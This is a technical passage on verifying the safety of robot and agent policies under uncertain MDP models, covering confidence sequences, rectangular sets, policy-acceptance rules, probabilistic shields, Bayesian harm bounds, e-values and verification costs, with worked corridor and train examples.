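For a policy that crosses the corridor once and then takes the detour forever, α + ε overstates the risk. The loop can err only if θ is above 0.05, and a robot that crosses by mistake still slips only with probability θ. If θ = 0.08, the total probability of a violation is at most 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. If θ is at or below 0.05, it is at most 0.05. The true probability approaches α + ε only when the robot chooses among several policies and a wrong choice nearly always ends in a violation.

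### What the bound means for one record

The bound describes how the whole procedure performs before anyone has seen the data. In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) study recommendations that come with a high-probability bound on their loss. They interpret a low bound to mean that either the loss is low or an event with probability at most α has occurred. The bound does not give the probability that the recommended action is safe, given this particular record.

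Suppose operators run the loop in 1,000 buildings with α = 0.05. In 900 of them θ is 0.08, and in the other 100 it is 0.02. The loop will eventually open all 100 good corridors, and on average it may open up to 45 of the bad ones. If it opens 45, then 31% of the 145 open corridors are unsafe. If all 1,000 buildings had θ = 0.08, every open corridor would be unsafe. The guarantee holds in both cases, since the loop opens at most 5% of the bad corridors on average. The operators would need to know how common bad corridors are to calculate the probability that a particular open corridor is safe.

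Andrews and Chen mention an extreme confidence set that ignores the data. It is empty with probability α and otherwise contains every model, so it is technically valid. An empty set proves that coverage has failed, but a verifier that searches it for a dangerous model will find none and certify anything. The loop therefore has to treat an empty set as an alarm and use the fallback.

### Risk that accumulates when policies change

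The α + ε bound applies when the robot keeps the policy it adopted. But shrinking-set verification is attractive because the robot can switch to better policies as the set shrinks. Suppose it starts with the detour and then switches ten times, each time to a policy whose worst-case risk from the robot's present state is at most ε = 0.01. Each of these policies can increase the total risk by as much as 0.01 while it is in use. The probability that coverage ever fails counts only once, so the bound for the whole run is α + 0.10.

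The total can come close to this. Suppose θ is 0.01 and the loop has already established that it is no higher. The policy "cross once, then always detour" has a risk of 0.01, so the verifier accepts it. After a clean crossing, the robot proposes the same policy again, and the risk from its present state is again 0.01. Even though every verification is correct, the probability that the robot has slipped is 1 − 0.99^10, or 0.096, after ten such changes and 0.63 after a hundred.

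One solution is to give each change its own share of ε, just as the union bound splits α. This works for any plausible set, but later policies get smaller and smaller shares.

### A rule for accepting new policies

If the plausible set is rectangular, there is a better solution. In a rectangular set, nature can pick the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, so the verifier can compute the worst-case risk one step at a time. If policy π takes action a in state s, then

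W(π, s) = the largest value of Σ p(s′) W(π, s′) among the distributions p in C(s, a),

where C(s, a) contains the plausible distributions over next states and W equals 1 in every unsafe state.

The rule is to accept a new policy only if its worst-case risk from the present state is no higher than that of the current policy. To see why this is enough, consider everything that can change the worst-case risk during one step:

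1. The robot moves. The true probabilities are among those that nature could have picked, so the expected worst-case risk after the move is at most the worst-case risk before it.
2. The data remove models. The maximum over a smaller set cannot be larger, and because of the running intersection the set never grows.
3. The robot changes policy. By the rule, this never raises the worst-case risk.

While the set contains θ*, the worst-case risk is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its present value. It starts at ε or below and would reach 1 at a violation, so by Ville's inequality, a violation while θ* is in the set has probability at most ε. Adding the probability that coverage fails, which is at most α, again bounds the total probability of a violation by α + ε, now for any number of changes.

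In the repeated-crossings example, the rule stops the robot after the first crossing. Only the detour then remains under the old policy, and it has zero risk, so the verifier rejects "cross once more".

The rule can be relaxed a little without losing the guarantee. The verifier can compare the new policy's risk over the new set with the old policy's risk over the *old* set, the one on which it accepted that policy. Suppose the robot has permission for five more crossings when the largest plausible θ is 0.002, which gives a risk of just under 0.01. Supervised trials then lower the largest plausible θ to 0.001, which halves the risk of those five crossings. The strict rule would hold the robot to this lower risk, so it would gain nothing from the trials. The relaxed rule lets it plan ten crossings instead of five.

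The one-step calculation can fail if the set is not rectangular. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms at random, and the plausible set contains only two models. In model A, crossing the left room causes a slip with probability 0.02 and the right room is dry. In model B, the rooms are swapped. Before the robot enters, the risk is 0.01 under either model. After it enters, the worst-case risk is 0.02 in either room, although the engineers have learned nothing about the floors. If each room also has a ramp with a known slip probability of 0.02, the rule now allows the robot to use it, which makes the total risk 0.02, twice the limit of 0.01 that the verifier checked at the start.

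The smallest rectangular set containing A and B also includes a model in which both floors are slippery. That model makes the initial worst-case risk 0.02, so the verifier refuses from the beginning, which is safe but less permissive. The joint set for two corridors described earlier also grows when it is made rectangular. It allowed θ₁ to reach 0.080 only when θ₂ was close to 0, but the rectangular set allows both to be 0.080 together, which is worse than the 0.054 that two separate tests gave.

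Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that rectangular sets are in general the only ones for which step-by-step calculation gives the right answer. Some other sets work if rewards don't depend on the next state, but each can be replaced by a rectangular set that gives every policy the same value as the original set does.

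Engineers already use quantities of this kind for single models. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the state whose expected decrease at each step implies safety for the whole run. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) points out that the guarantee can lapse if the environment deviates from the assumed model, and adds an alarm that tests the expected decrease by betting against it. The worst-case risk over a rectangular set meets the decrease condition under every model in the set, so it needs no such alarm as long as the set contains the true model.

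### Shields for whole runs

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses how risk accumulates in the simpler setting where the MDP is known. A common kind of probabilistic shield, the δ-shield, judges each action by how much it raises the lowest risk still achievable. In one example, an agent faces two optional risks of 0.1 each and then an unavoidable risk of 0.1. Each optional risk may look tolerable by itself, but taking both raises the total from 0.1 to 0.271. In a power-management benchmark with a limit of 0.01, one version of the δ-shield allowed every action a reward-seeking agent proposed, and the violation probability was 0.479.

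A natural fix is to keep a running total of added risk. Each action adds its extra risk compared with the safest action, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. With a limit of 0.2 in the example, the agent may add 0.1 to the unavoidable risk. The first optional risk adds 0.09, and the second would bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

Even this tally doesn't guarantee safety, because it only covers the path the agent took. Suppose an agent is sent at random to one of two rooms, with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the agent's probability of dying must not exceed 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one room is within this limit, but one that would choose it in both is certain to die. When an agent chooses the fatal action in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in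 the right one. A shield that allows the fatal action in both rooms is unsafe, because it lets the second kind of agent die. A shield that blocks it in either room interferes with an agent that would choose it only there and so was within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP for which no shield can always be safe and never block an acceptable policy.

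The example of the rooms also shows that verifying again at every step can be dangerous. Suppose the shield starts by allowing only safe actions, and the agent then proposes the fatal action in the left room. The risk with this one exception would be 0.5, so the shield allows it. In a run that leads to the right room, it would allow the fatal action there for the same reason. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but the procedure as a whole lets the agent die with certainty. Heck and colleagues prove that updating at every step can fail in this way, and they update their shields between episodes instead.

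The acceptance rule for policies avoids the problem because the verifier sees the whole policy, including what the robot would do in the room it didn't enter. But the robot must commit to a policy in advance, and this first policy determines how the risk is divided between the rooms. If the policy takes the safe action in the left room, the robot cannot switch to the fatal one after arriving there.

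The safe shields of Heck and colleagues divide the allowance in a similar way, based on the actions that agents have proposed so far. In a small grid with slippery cells and a limit of 0.2, the shield that learns between episodes allowed 94% of a reward-seeking agent's actions, compared with 2% under a classical shield that permits only the safest ones. The violation probability was 0.125. The gains vary a lot. For an agent acting at random in one of the drone benchmarks, both shields allowed 72%. All these results assume a known MDP, so they show how much freedom a whole-run limit leaves before a plausible set of models restricts it further.

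### Theories with prior weights

The rule above needs an MDP. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound for much more general models, called theories. A theory assigns probabilities to the next observation given all earlier ones, so the data may depend on the past in any way. The designers supply a finite or countably infinite list of theories and give each a prior weight. The true theory must be on the list with a weight above zero.

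Their main lemma is that one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory is a supermartingale. After an observation z, Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the true theory by P*(z)/M(z), where P*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and M(z) is the average probability of z over all theories, weighted by their current posteriors. The inverse posterior is therefore multiplied by M(z)/P*(z). If the true theory generates z, the expected value of this factor is the sum of P*(z) × M(z)/P*(z), which simplifies to the sum of M(z) and is at most 1. The factor is the same kind of betting ticket as before, with bets placed according to the average of all theories. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − α, the posterior of the true theory *never* falls below α times its prior.

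Bengio and colleagues show that this can't be improved in general. Suppose there are two theories, and a particular first observation is certain under the false one but has probability α under the true one. After that, the two make identical predictions. With probability α, that observation occurs, and the true theory's posterior probability drops to little more than α times its prior, if that prior was small, and stays there.

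One way to bound harm is to rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each theory whose posterior is at least a cutoff c times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The resulting set is always finite, even if the list of theories is infinite. If c is below α times the prior weight of the true theory, the set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability.

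For the corridor, the list might be the slip rates 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 0.20, each with a prior weight of 0.05. With α = 0.05, the cutoff must be just under 0.0025. After 108 clean crossings, the set no longer contains any rate above 0.05, and the robot may cross. The uniform mixture took 158 crossings, partly because it also covers rates between 0.05 and 0.06 and above 0.20.

The result depends heavily on the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody knows. Suppose the designers think a rate of 0.06 is unlikely and give it a weight of 0.001. If they keep the same cutoff, the set excludes this theory before the first crossing, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a building where it is true. To protect that building, they would need a cutoff below 0.00005. A lower cutoff keeps more theories, so the worst case becomes more pessimistic.

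The lemma also supports a rule that doesn't require guessing the true theory's weight. This rule, which Kirschner and colleagues derive for Bayesian updating, keeps every theory whose posterior is at least α times its own prior. But on a long list it can keep far too many theories. For example, one theory might say that the floor behaves normally for 999 crossings and then makes every robot fall. It predicts the first 999 crossings exactly as well as the true theory does, so the rule keeps it whenever it keeps the true theory, and the worst-case risk of a fall on crossing 1,000 is 1. The cutoff of Bengio and colleagues removes this theory if its prior weight is low enough. This makes the bound usable, but the prior rather than the data has then ruled out the sudden failure.

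They also prove a weaker bound that avoids the ranking. It is the largest product of posterior and harm probability over all theories, divided by α times the prior of the true theory. With α = 0.05 and a prior of 0.01, the divisor is 0.0005, so a theory with a posterior of 1% and a harm probability of 5% raises the bound to 1, which is useless. If observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the harm probability under the theory with the largest such product eventually bounds the true harm probability without any divisor. However, the proof doesn't specify how much data this requires, so it can't certify an action at a particular time.

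Bengio and colleagues propose applying the bound to one action at a time, so risk accumulates across actions here too. They note, in connection with a bandit simulation, that an agent that takes 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each comes to harm with probability 0.93.

### Whether a cleverer rule could do better

Worst-case choice may look crude, and one might hope to get a lower risk bound from the same data in some other way. Andrews and Chen prove that this hope is mistaken, at least for decisions that come with a high-probability bound on their loss. For any rule that produces such pairs of decisions and bounds, there is a confidence set for which worst-case choice gives a bound that is at least as low. (If no decision attains the minimum exactly, worst-case choice may have to settle for one that comes arbitrarily close.)

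The proof constructs a confidence set from the risk bound. Suppose a rule selects a policy π and gives an upper bound R on its risk, and this bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. The set of models θ with V(π, θ) ≤ R contains the true model exactly when the bound holds, so it is a valid confidence set. The worst-case risk of π over this set is at most R, and choosing the policy with the lowest worst-case risk can only reduce it. If the bounds hold at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, the same argument gives a confidence sequence.

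The theorem matters when choosing between routes. Suppose one route has an estimated slip rate of 0.02 with an upper limit of 0.06, and another has an estimate of 0.03 with an upper limit of 0.045. An engineer who picks the route with the lower estimate can promise only that the slip rate is at most 0.06. Picking the route with the lower limit reduces that bound to 0.045. Andrews and Chen find a real example among language models ranked by user ratings, adjusted for price. Among the non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 had a higher estimated score than Mimo 2.5, but Mimo 2.5 had a less noisy estimate and a better guaranteed score.

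The theorem doesn't identify the best confidence set, and the set constructed in the backwards argument may not be rectangular or easy to search. The theorem also ranks rules only by how low their bounds are. An engineer with a reliable prior might cause less harm on average by minimising expected risk, but without such a bound.

### When the stakes depend on the data

The α + ε bound gives every violation the same weight, however much damage it does. People often risk more when the evidence looks good, for instance by letting the robot carry more fragile goods after a long run without violations. A bound on the probability of error doesn't limit the expected damage if the errors coincide with the decisions that risk the most damage.

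Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows how this goes wrong with p-values, the usual measure of evidence in fixed-sample tests. Suppose someone wants to keep the expected loss from acting on a false discovery below ℓ, and has three possible actions that would lose 20ℓ, 100ℓ and 500ℓ if the discovery is false. If they take the most drastic action whose loss, multiplied by the p-value, is at most ℓ, the expected loss is 2.6ℓ. If other people decide which action is available after seeing the data, it can be 3ℓ, and with more actions it can grow without limit.

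Replacing the p-value with an e-value fixes the problem, provided the decision-maker takes an action only if its loss under the hypothesis is at most the e-value times ℓ. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected loss is at most ℓ. This holds no matter how the available actions depend on the data.

In the corridor, the e-value against "θ is at least 0.05" is 20.8 after 158 clean crossings and 142 after 200. The permitted loss therefore rises from 20.8ℓ to 142ℓ, whereas a plausible set with a fixed α simply excludes θ = 0.05 in both cases. If the robot instead slips on crossing 159, as in the earlier example, the permitted loss falls to 2.6ℓ. The running intersection doesn't prevent this drop, because the highest e-value reached so far is not itself an e-value.

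Andrews and Chen use a method that Grünwald proposed in 2023, which extends the rule from one hypothesis to a set of models. For each model, the operators divide the loss of an action by the e-value against that model, and they take the largest result as the action's certificate. Strong evidence against a model reduces its influence but never removes the model from the set. Andrews and Chen prove that if the operators act only when the certificate is at most C, and otherwise use a fallback whose loss is C, their expected loss is at most 2C, even when a single loss has no upper limit. Half of this bound allows for the fallback, so the bound is C if the fallback causes no loss.

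This protection can make the rule very strict. The e-value against a model that fits well is usually far below 1, and the rule then permits only losses far below the operators' limit. After 1,000 crossings with 20 slips, the uniform mixture gives an e-value of about 0.011 against θ = 0.02. If 0.02 is the true rate, the robot may cross only if the expected loss is at most about 1% of the limit. The gambler can prevent this by keeping half the money out of the bets. The e-value then never falls below 0.5, but the permitted loss is halved when the evidence is strong.

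Operators may also have several kinds of damage to limit, each with its own budget. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) prove that e-values can certify a set of actions from which operators can choose after seeing the data, with every expected loss staying within its budget. Conversely, every procedure with this guarantee corresponds to some family of e-values. They use this result to find and use any unused budget. In an image-classification experiment with a target risk of 15%, a standard method had a risk of 14.21%. Their improved version had a risk of 14.95% and reduced the average number of labels per prediction from 10.77 to 8.92.

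## The cost of repeating verification as the set shrinks

Proving a property of a single model takes one run of the verifier, while verifying a shrinking set takes many runs, each of which has to find the worst case over a whole set of models. In the corridor example a run is a single comparison, but it takes 38 minutes on one of the larger benchmarks below, a simulated Mars rover with 1.7 million states.

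### Value iteration with a worst case inside it

Value iteration is the standard way to compute risk in a known MDP. It starts with a risk of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. It then sweeps through the safe states repeatedly. For each one, it finds the action that gives the lowest average risk over the next states, and sets the state's risk to that average. Over many sweeps, the risks approach the lowest achievable probability of a violation.

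Robust value iteration adds one step. For each action, the program first finds the plausible distribution over next states that makes the average as high as possible:

W(s) = the minimum over actions a of the maximum over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′) W(s′).

Suppose the robot crossing a longer corridor can reach the far end, fall, or stop at a second wet patch, from which it has a 0.1 chance of falling later. In 300 supervised crossings, it reached the far end 270 times, stopped at the patch 24 times and fell 6 times. A single-model proof based on these frequencies puts the risk of falling at 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.028.

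For an interval MDP, the engineers can run a uniform-mixture test on each outcome, with a third of α = 0.05 for each. The intervals are 0.822 to 0.953 for the far end, 0.033 to 0.153 for the patch and 0.002 to 0.070 for a fall. The verifier finds the worst distribution greedily. It first gives every outcome its lower bound, which leaves 0.143 of the probability to assign, starting with the worst outcome. It adds 0.068 to the fall, which brings it to its upper bound, and the remaining 0.075 to the patch, which brings it to 0.108. The far end stays at 0.822, and the worst-case risk is 0.070 + 0.108 × 0.1, or about 0.081.

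The greedy choice is optimal because moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one can never raise the risk. The only substantial work it adds to an ordinary average is sorting the next states by their current risk. Most actions have only a handful of next states, so a robust sweep takes a small multiple of the computation of an ordinary one. Givan, Leach and Dean's original algorithm for interval MDPs already used sorting.

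The number of sweeps can matter more. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, computed the expected travel time of an underwater glider over two sets of models learned from the same data. The true value is about 76. With the looser set, the worst case was 35,254 and solving took 52 seconds. With the tighter set, the worst case was 76 and solving took 2 seconds. The likely reason is that the looser set allows transition probabilities that delay the glider almost indefinitely, so the program needs many sweeps to add up the delay. On the other large benchmarks, solving times were similar for both sets. Later runs in the loop may therefore be faster than early ones, but engineers can't count on it.

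### Searching a likelihood-based set

The single bet against a whole distribution over next states, described earlier, gives the set of distributions under which the data are likely enough. A distribution p is in the set if Σ nᵢ log pᵢ is above a threshold, where nᵢ is the number of times outcome i occurred. This set has no separate lower and upper bounds for each outcome. The greedy step doesn't work here because raising one outcome's probability changes how far the others can move.

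Kueffner and colleagues prove that a search over one number is still enough, however many next states there are. The reason is a short calculation with Lagrange multipliers. If Wᵢ is the current risk of outcome i, the worst distribution has the form

pᵢ = c nᵢ / (λ − Wᵢ),

where λ is larger than every Wᵢ and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ is very large, these are just the observed frequencies. As λ falls towards the highest Wᵢ, probability moves to the riskier outcomes, so the expected risk rises and the likelihood of the data falls. The verifier therefore halves the range for λ repeatedly until the distribution lies on the edge of the set.

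For the 300 crossings, the search ends at λ ≈ 1.325. The worst distribution gives 0.843 to the far end, 0.081 to the patch and 0.076 to a fall, and the risk is 0.084. This is slightly worse than the 0.081 from the intervals, even though using intervals meant splitting α three ways. The single bet requires learning the whole distribution, while in this example only the probability of a fall matters much. This result isn't typical, since Kueffner and colleagues usually needed the fewest samples with the single bet.

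An outcome that has never occurred needs separate treatment because the formula assigns it zero probability. If it is also the worst outcome, λ may fall to that outcome's risk while the likelihood of the data still meets the threshold. The verifier then assigns the outcome as much probability as the threshold allows.

Thirty halvings determine λ to about nine digits. Each halving requires a logarithm for every outcome that has occurred, so the step takes tens of times as much computation as an ordinary average. For a given precision, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of next states.

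### What rectangular sets give away

Both searches handle each state and action separately, which is correct only for a rectangular set. Suppose a robot carries a tall load over two tiles made of the same material, so both have the same slip probability θ, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. A slip on the first tile tilts the load, and a slip on the second straightens it. The load falls if the robot slips on the first tile but not on the second, so the probability of a fall is θ(1 − θ). Its maximum is 0.21, at θ = 0.3.

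A rectangular set allows a different θ for each tile, so the worst case has θ = 0.3 for the first tile and θ = 0.1 for the second, which gives a risk of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. With a risk limit of 0.25, the verifier would reject a crossing that is acceptable for every plausible θ.

This loss does not occur if any slip counts as a violation. The worst case is then θ = 0.3 on both tiles for either kind of set, with a risk of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The loss appears only when a high θ raises the risk in one place and lowers it in another.

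Engineers can sometimes avoid it by changing the model. If they treat crossing both tiles as a single action, that action fails with probability θ(1 − θ), and nature can choose only one θ. The worst case is then 0.21 again. This works only if the robot doesn't need to make a decision between the tiles.

One can't generally verify over the original set. Schnitzer and colleagues note that finding the best policy for a set with dependencies between states is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. The previous section's rule for accepting new policies during a run also works only with a rectangular set.

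### Sets for parametric MDPs

A parametric MDP records the dependencies by writing each transition probability as an expression in a few shared unknowns. In the rover benchmark, for example, the rover communicates over unreliable channels. In a simplified version with two channels, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The engineers know the weights v₁ and v₂ for every position but not the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂.

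One advantage is statistical, since transitions with the same expression have the same probability and the learner can pool their data. If ten wet tiles share a slip probability, the learner needs 158 crossings without a slip, counted across all ten, to establish that the probability is below 0.05. If the engineers treat the tiles as unrelated and split α = 0.05 among them, the learner needs 208 such crossings of each tile.

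Schnitzer and colleagues also combine the intervals learned for different expressions. Each interval, say from 0.4 to 0.7 for v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, limits θ₁ and θ₂ to a strip between two parallel lines. The values that satisfy all the intervals form a polytope, a region with flat sides. For example, suppose one transition has probability θ, another has probability 1 − θ, and both intervals run from 0.4 to 0.7. The second interval implies that θ is between 0.3 and 0.6, so the two together limit θ to between 0.4 and 0.6. The polytope can even narrow the interval for a transition that nobody has sampled.

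The exact set that the polytope defines is still not rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in larger sets that are. They offer three choices:

- The tightest lets nature choose a point of the polytope separately for each state and action. The verifier then solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for each state and action in every sweep. With few unknowns, it can instead list the corners of the polytope once and compare them.
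- The second choice computes the smallest and largest value of each expression over the polytope. This takes two linear programs per expression, all solved before the first sweep. The result is an ordinary interval MDP, so the sweeps themselves are as cheap as before.
- The third computes the smallest and largest value of each unknown instead. With six unknowns this takes only 12 linear programs, but it can lose a lot of information. If the data show that θ₁ and θ₂ have an average of exactly 0.5 and nothing else, each can still be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the bounds on the average become 0 and 1 too.

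None of the three helps with the two tiles when each is a separate action. Nature can still use 0.3 on the first tile and 0.1 on the second, because both values belong to the polytope. The method recovers what is lost by computing each interval without the others' data, but it still lets nature choose inconsistent values in different states.

If the expressions contain products of unknowns, the region no longer has flat sides. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each product with four linear inequalities, called McCormick envelopes, that hold whenever the unknowns are within their known bounds. For example, if two unknowns are known to lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and both are actually 0.2, their product is 0.04, but the inequalities allow anything from 0.03 to 0.05. Tighter bounds on the unknowns give tighter inequalities, which can tighten the bounds further, so the program repeats this step several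 times.

The table gives bounds and running times for five of their benchmarks. For each, they sampled 100,000 runs and computed the lowest and highest plausible values of the policy that is best in the true model. The value is an amount of money in the betting games, a probability of success for the aircraft and the rover, and a travel time for the glider. The baseline already pools data for identical expressions.

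| Benchmark | States | Pooled intervals only | Bounds on each expression | Polytope for each state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 93,825 | 17.5–263, 25 s | 56.5–65.5, 53 s | 56.5–65.5, 38 s |
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.63–0.92, 11 min | 0.75–0.85, 15 min | 0.77–0.84, 74 min |
| Mars rover (small) | 191,868 | 0–0.80, 92 s | 0.49–0.52, 115 s | over 2 hours |
| Glider | 4,757 | 66.4–35,254, 53 s | 75.6–76.0, 49 s | over 2 hours |
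| Two betting games at once | 151,556 | 13–110, 21 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

For the rover, the intervals alone give a lower bound of 0 on the probability of success. Another 23 seconds of computing raises it to 0.49. Bounding each expression is probably the best default, but its computing time depends on the number of expressions. The two simultaneous betting games have 185,209 expressions, and only the third method, which bounds the three unknowns, finished in time. It took 11 minutes and gave bounds of 25.4 and 31.7.

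Schnitzer and colleagues use intervals that are valid at only one sample size, so the loop would need confidence sequences instead. The geometry does not change, because it only requires all the intervals to be correct at the same time.

The polytope can also be empty, which means that either some interval excludes the true value or the expressions are wrong. If the expressions are right, this happens with probability at most α, so an empty polytope is evidence against the model's structure. Schnitzer and colleagues then go back to the pooled intervals and call this safe, but wrong expressions may also have led the learner to pool data from unrelated transitions. The loop should treat an empty polytope as an alarm, as it should any empty plausible set.

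### Computing the safe parameters once

So far, every change in the data has led to a new worst-case calculation. The alternative is to work out in advance which models a policy is safe under. In the corridor, the policy "cross once, then always detour" is acceptable for every θ from 0 to 0.05. Once the engineers know this, they only have to check that the plausible set lies inside that range.

*Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate, 2015) defines such a set of safe parameters for systems with partly unknown dynamics. It concentrates on linear systems in which the state changes in a known way and the measured output depends linearly on unknown parameters. For a given sequence of inputs, a requirement such as "the temperature stays below 30 degrees" is a linear inequality in the parameters at each time. The safe set contains the parameters that satisfy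 all these inequalities. If the time horizon is finite and the inputs range over a polytope, a finite number of inequalities is enough, because the worst input is always at a corner of the polytope.

Checking a plausible set against such a region takes far less work than solving an MDP again. For linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, the plausible set is close to an ellipsoid, and a simple formula gives how far an ellipsoid extends in any direction. The verifier uses this formula to check the ellipsoid against each flat side of the safe region.

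Haesaert and colleagues start from a prior over the parameters and calculate the posterior probability that the parameters are in the safe set, instead of checking inclusion. This probability directly measures confidence in the property, but unlike a confidence sequence, it depends on the prior.

Precomputing also avoids the rectangular loss, because it holds each θ fixed across all states. In the two-tile example with a risk limit of 0.21, θ is safe when θ(1 − θ) ≤ 0.21, which means θ is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. The plausible range from 0.1 to 0.3 lies inside this set, so the verifier permits the crossing. A rectangular calculation would permit it only if the limit were at least 0.27.

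However, the method moves the work to the design stage, where it may be much harder. For a fixed policy in a parametric MDP, the risk is a ratio of two polynomials in the unknowns, and the polynomials can become enormous when there are many unknowns. Each policy also has its own safe set, so the method suits a robot that chooses from a short list of policies better than one that keeps learning new ones.

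### A proof with the bounds left open

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write a safety proof that treats the bounds on the unknown quantities as symbols. They use differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems in which a computer makes decisions at intervals and differential equations describe what happens in between. The shield fills in numbers for the bounds while the system runs and replaces them as it learns. The proof holds for any numbers that correctly bound the true values.

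The first adaptive example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train has position x and speed v, and at least once every T seconds the controller commands an acceleration u between −B and A. The actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ measures how strongly the train responds to the command and φ is a constant disturbance, such as a slope. The shield's only information about these parameters is that θ lies between θ_min and θ_max and that φ is at most φ_max.

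At full braking, the train is sure to slow down at a rate of at least

b = θ_min B − φ_max.

A train with speed v that brakes at rate b stops within v²/2b. The invariant, the condition that must hold at all times, is that b is positive and x + v²/2b ≤ e. In other words, the train can always still stop in time. A command u ≥ 0 could produce an acceleration as high as a = θ_max u + φ_max, so the shield allows it only if

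x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b ≤ e.

The left side is where the train would stop if it accelerated at rate a for a whole cycle and then braked. For gentle braking, the worst case uses θ_min instead of θ_max. If the agent's proposed command fails the test, the shield brakes at full force.

Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, B is 1 m/s² and a cycle lasts one second. With initial bounds of 0.6 and 1.4 for θ and 0.1 for φ, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 m/s² and the stopping distance is 400 metres. The shield allows a command of u = 0.5 only if at least 453 metres remain. Later measurements tighten the bounds to 0.85 and 1.1 for θ and 0.05 for φ. The guaranteed braking rate rises to 0.8 m/s², the stopping distance falls to 250 metres, and the shield allows the same command with only 286 metres remaining. Putting the new bounds into the same formula is enough to make the shield more permissive.

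Feng and colleagues require the invariant to be monotone, so that tighter bounds can never turn an acceptable state into an unacceptable one. The train's invariant is monotone because b can only increase as the bounds tighten, and a larger b shortens the stopping distance. Without monotonicity, tightening a bound could leave a certifiably safe train with no permitted action. The engineers must also prove that the invariant implies safety, that every permitted action preserves it, that at least one permitted action always exists, and that each rule for updating a bound is sound.

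For Feng and colleagues' case studies, this came to 32 proof obligations. The proof assistant proved 27 of them with trivial help or none, and an experienced user can prove each of the others in under an hour. At run time the shield only evaluates formulas and averages measurements. With unoptimised code, this added less than 15% to the training time in every case study, and at most about 2.4 milliseconds per step. By this measure, the design needs almost as little computation at run time as a single-model proof. But someone has to find a suitable invariant by hand, which takes skill and may not be possible for every system.

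The train's bounds also have the weakness of rectangular sets, because the braking rate b combines the lowest θ with the highest φ even if the data exclude that pair.

Some unknowns vary from place to place. In another version, the track has an unknown slope whose effect on acceleration changes by at most k per metre. A measurement at one point constrains the slope's effect less tightly further along the track, so the shield loosens the bound as the train moves. With k = 0.002 m/s² per metre, a bound from 100 metres back is looser by 0.2 m/s².

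### Dividing the error budget

The train's shield receives measurements of the acceleration with Gaussian noise of known size. To bound θ, it compares pairs of measurements. If a command of 0 gives a measured acceleration of 0.05 and a command of 0.5 gives 0.55, the estimate of θ is (0.55 − 0.05)/(0.5 − 0) = 1. The shield averages several such estimates and adds a margin based on the tail of the Gaussian distribution, so that the probability that the bound is wrong is at most a chosen amount, such as 0.001.

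The shield subtracts this amount from a total budget, which corresponds to the error level α. If an update needs more than remains, the shield skips it. When the budget runs out, the bounds stay fixed, so the train stays as safe as before but the shield can't become more permissive. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever violating safety is at most the total budget. There is no separate ε because the train's motion is deterministic once θ and φ are fixed.

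A separate learned component decides which measurements to average and how much of the budget to use. It can base these decisions on which measurements are available, but not on their values, because otherwise it could take many measurements and keep only the favourable ones. The shield also never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle. What the train does next may depend on earlier measurements, so choosing among them again would be an indirect form of cherry-picking.

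The result is a confidence sequence by the definition used here, since all the bounds are correct at all times with probability at least 1 − α. It uses a union bound over updates rather than betting, and every update needs fresh data.

How much this restriction loosens the upper limit depends on how the shield groups its data. Suppose it has 1,000 measurements of one constant, the noise has standard deviation 1, and α is 0.05. A mixture confidence sequence that reuses all the data, tuned for about this many measurements, has an upper limit 0.09 above the measured average. If the shield instead makes ten updates with 100 measurements each, every limit is 0.26 above its batch's average, but the shield keeps the lowest of the ten, which on average is about 0.10 above the true value. With a separate update for each measurement, the lowest limit is on average about 0.65 above the true value. In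 this example, large batches therefore give a limit almost as tight as reusing all the data, but the first improvement comes later.

### When to verify again

Feng and colleagues' shield can update its formulas in every cycle. A design that has to solve an MDP again can do so only at selected times, but waiting doesn't weaken the guarantee. Suppose the verifier last ran at time s. If coverage holds, the true model is in the old set Cₛ as well as the current one, so the old proof remains valid. The only drawback of waiting is that the robot can't yet take the extra actions that newer data would allow.

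By this argument, the verifier can also run in the background while the robot works. By the time it finishes, the plausible set may have shrunk further and the robot will have moved. Value iteration computes the risk for every state, so the robot can look up the result for its current state. To change policy during a run, the robot still has to follow the acceptance rule.

A common schedule is to verify again whenever the data have doubled. In the corridor, a robot that never slips could get permission after 158 crossings. If the verifier runs after crossings 1, 2, 4 and so on, the robot has to wait until crossing 256, with 98 unnecessary supervised trials. Verifying each time the data grow by 10% limits the delay to about 16 crossings. Over a million crossings, this takes about 145 verifier runs, compared with 20 for doubling. For the large rover model, 20 runs would take about 13 hours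 of computing and 145 runs almost four days.
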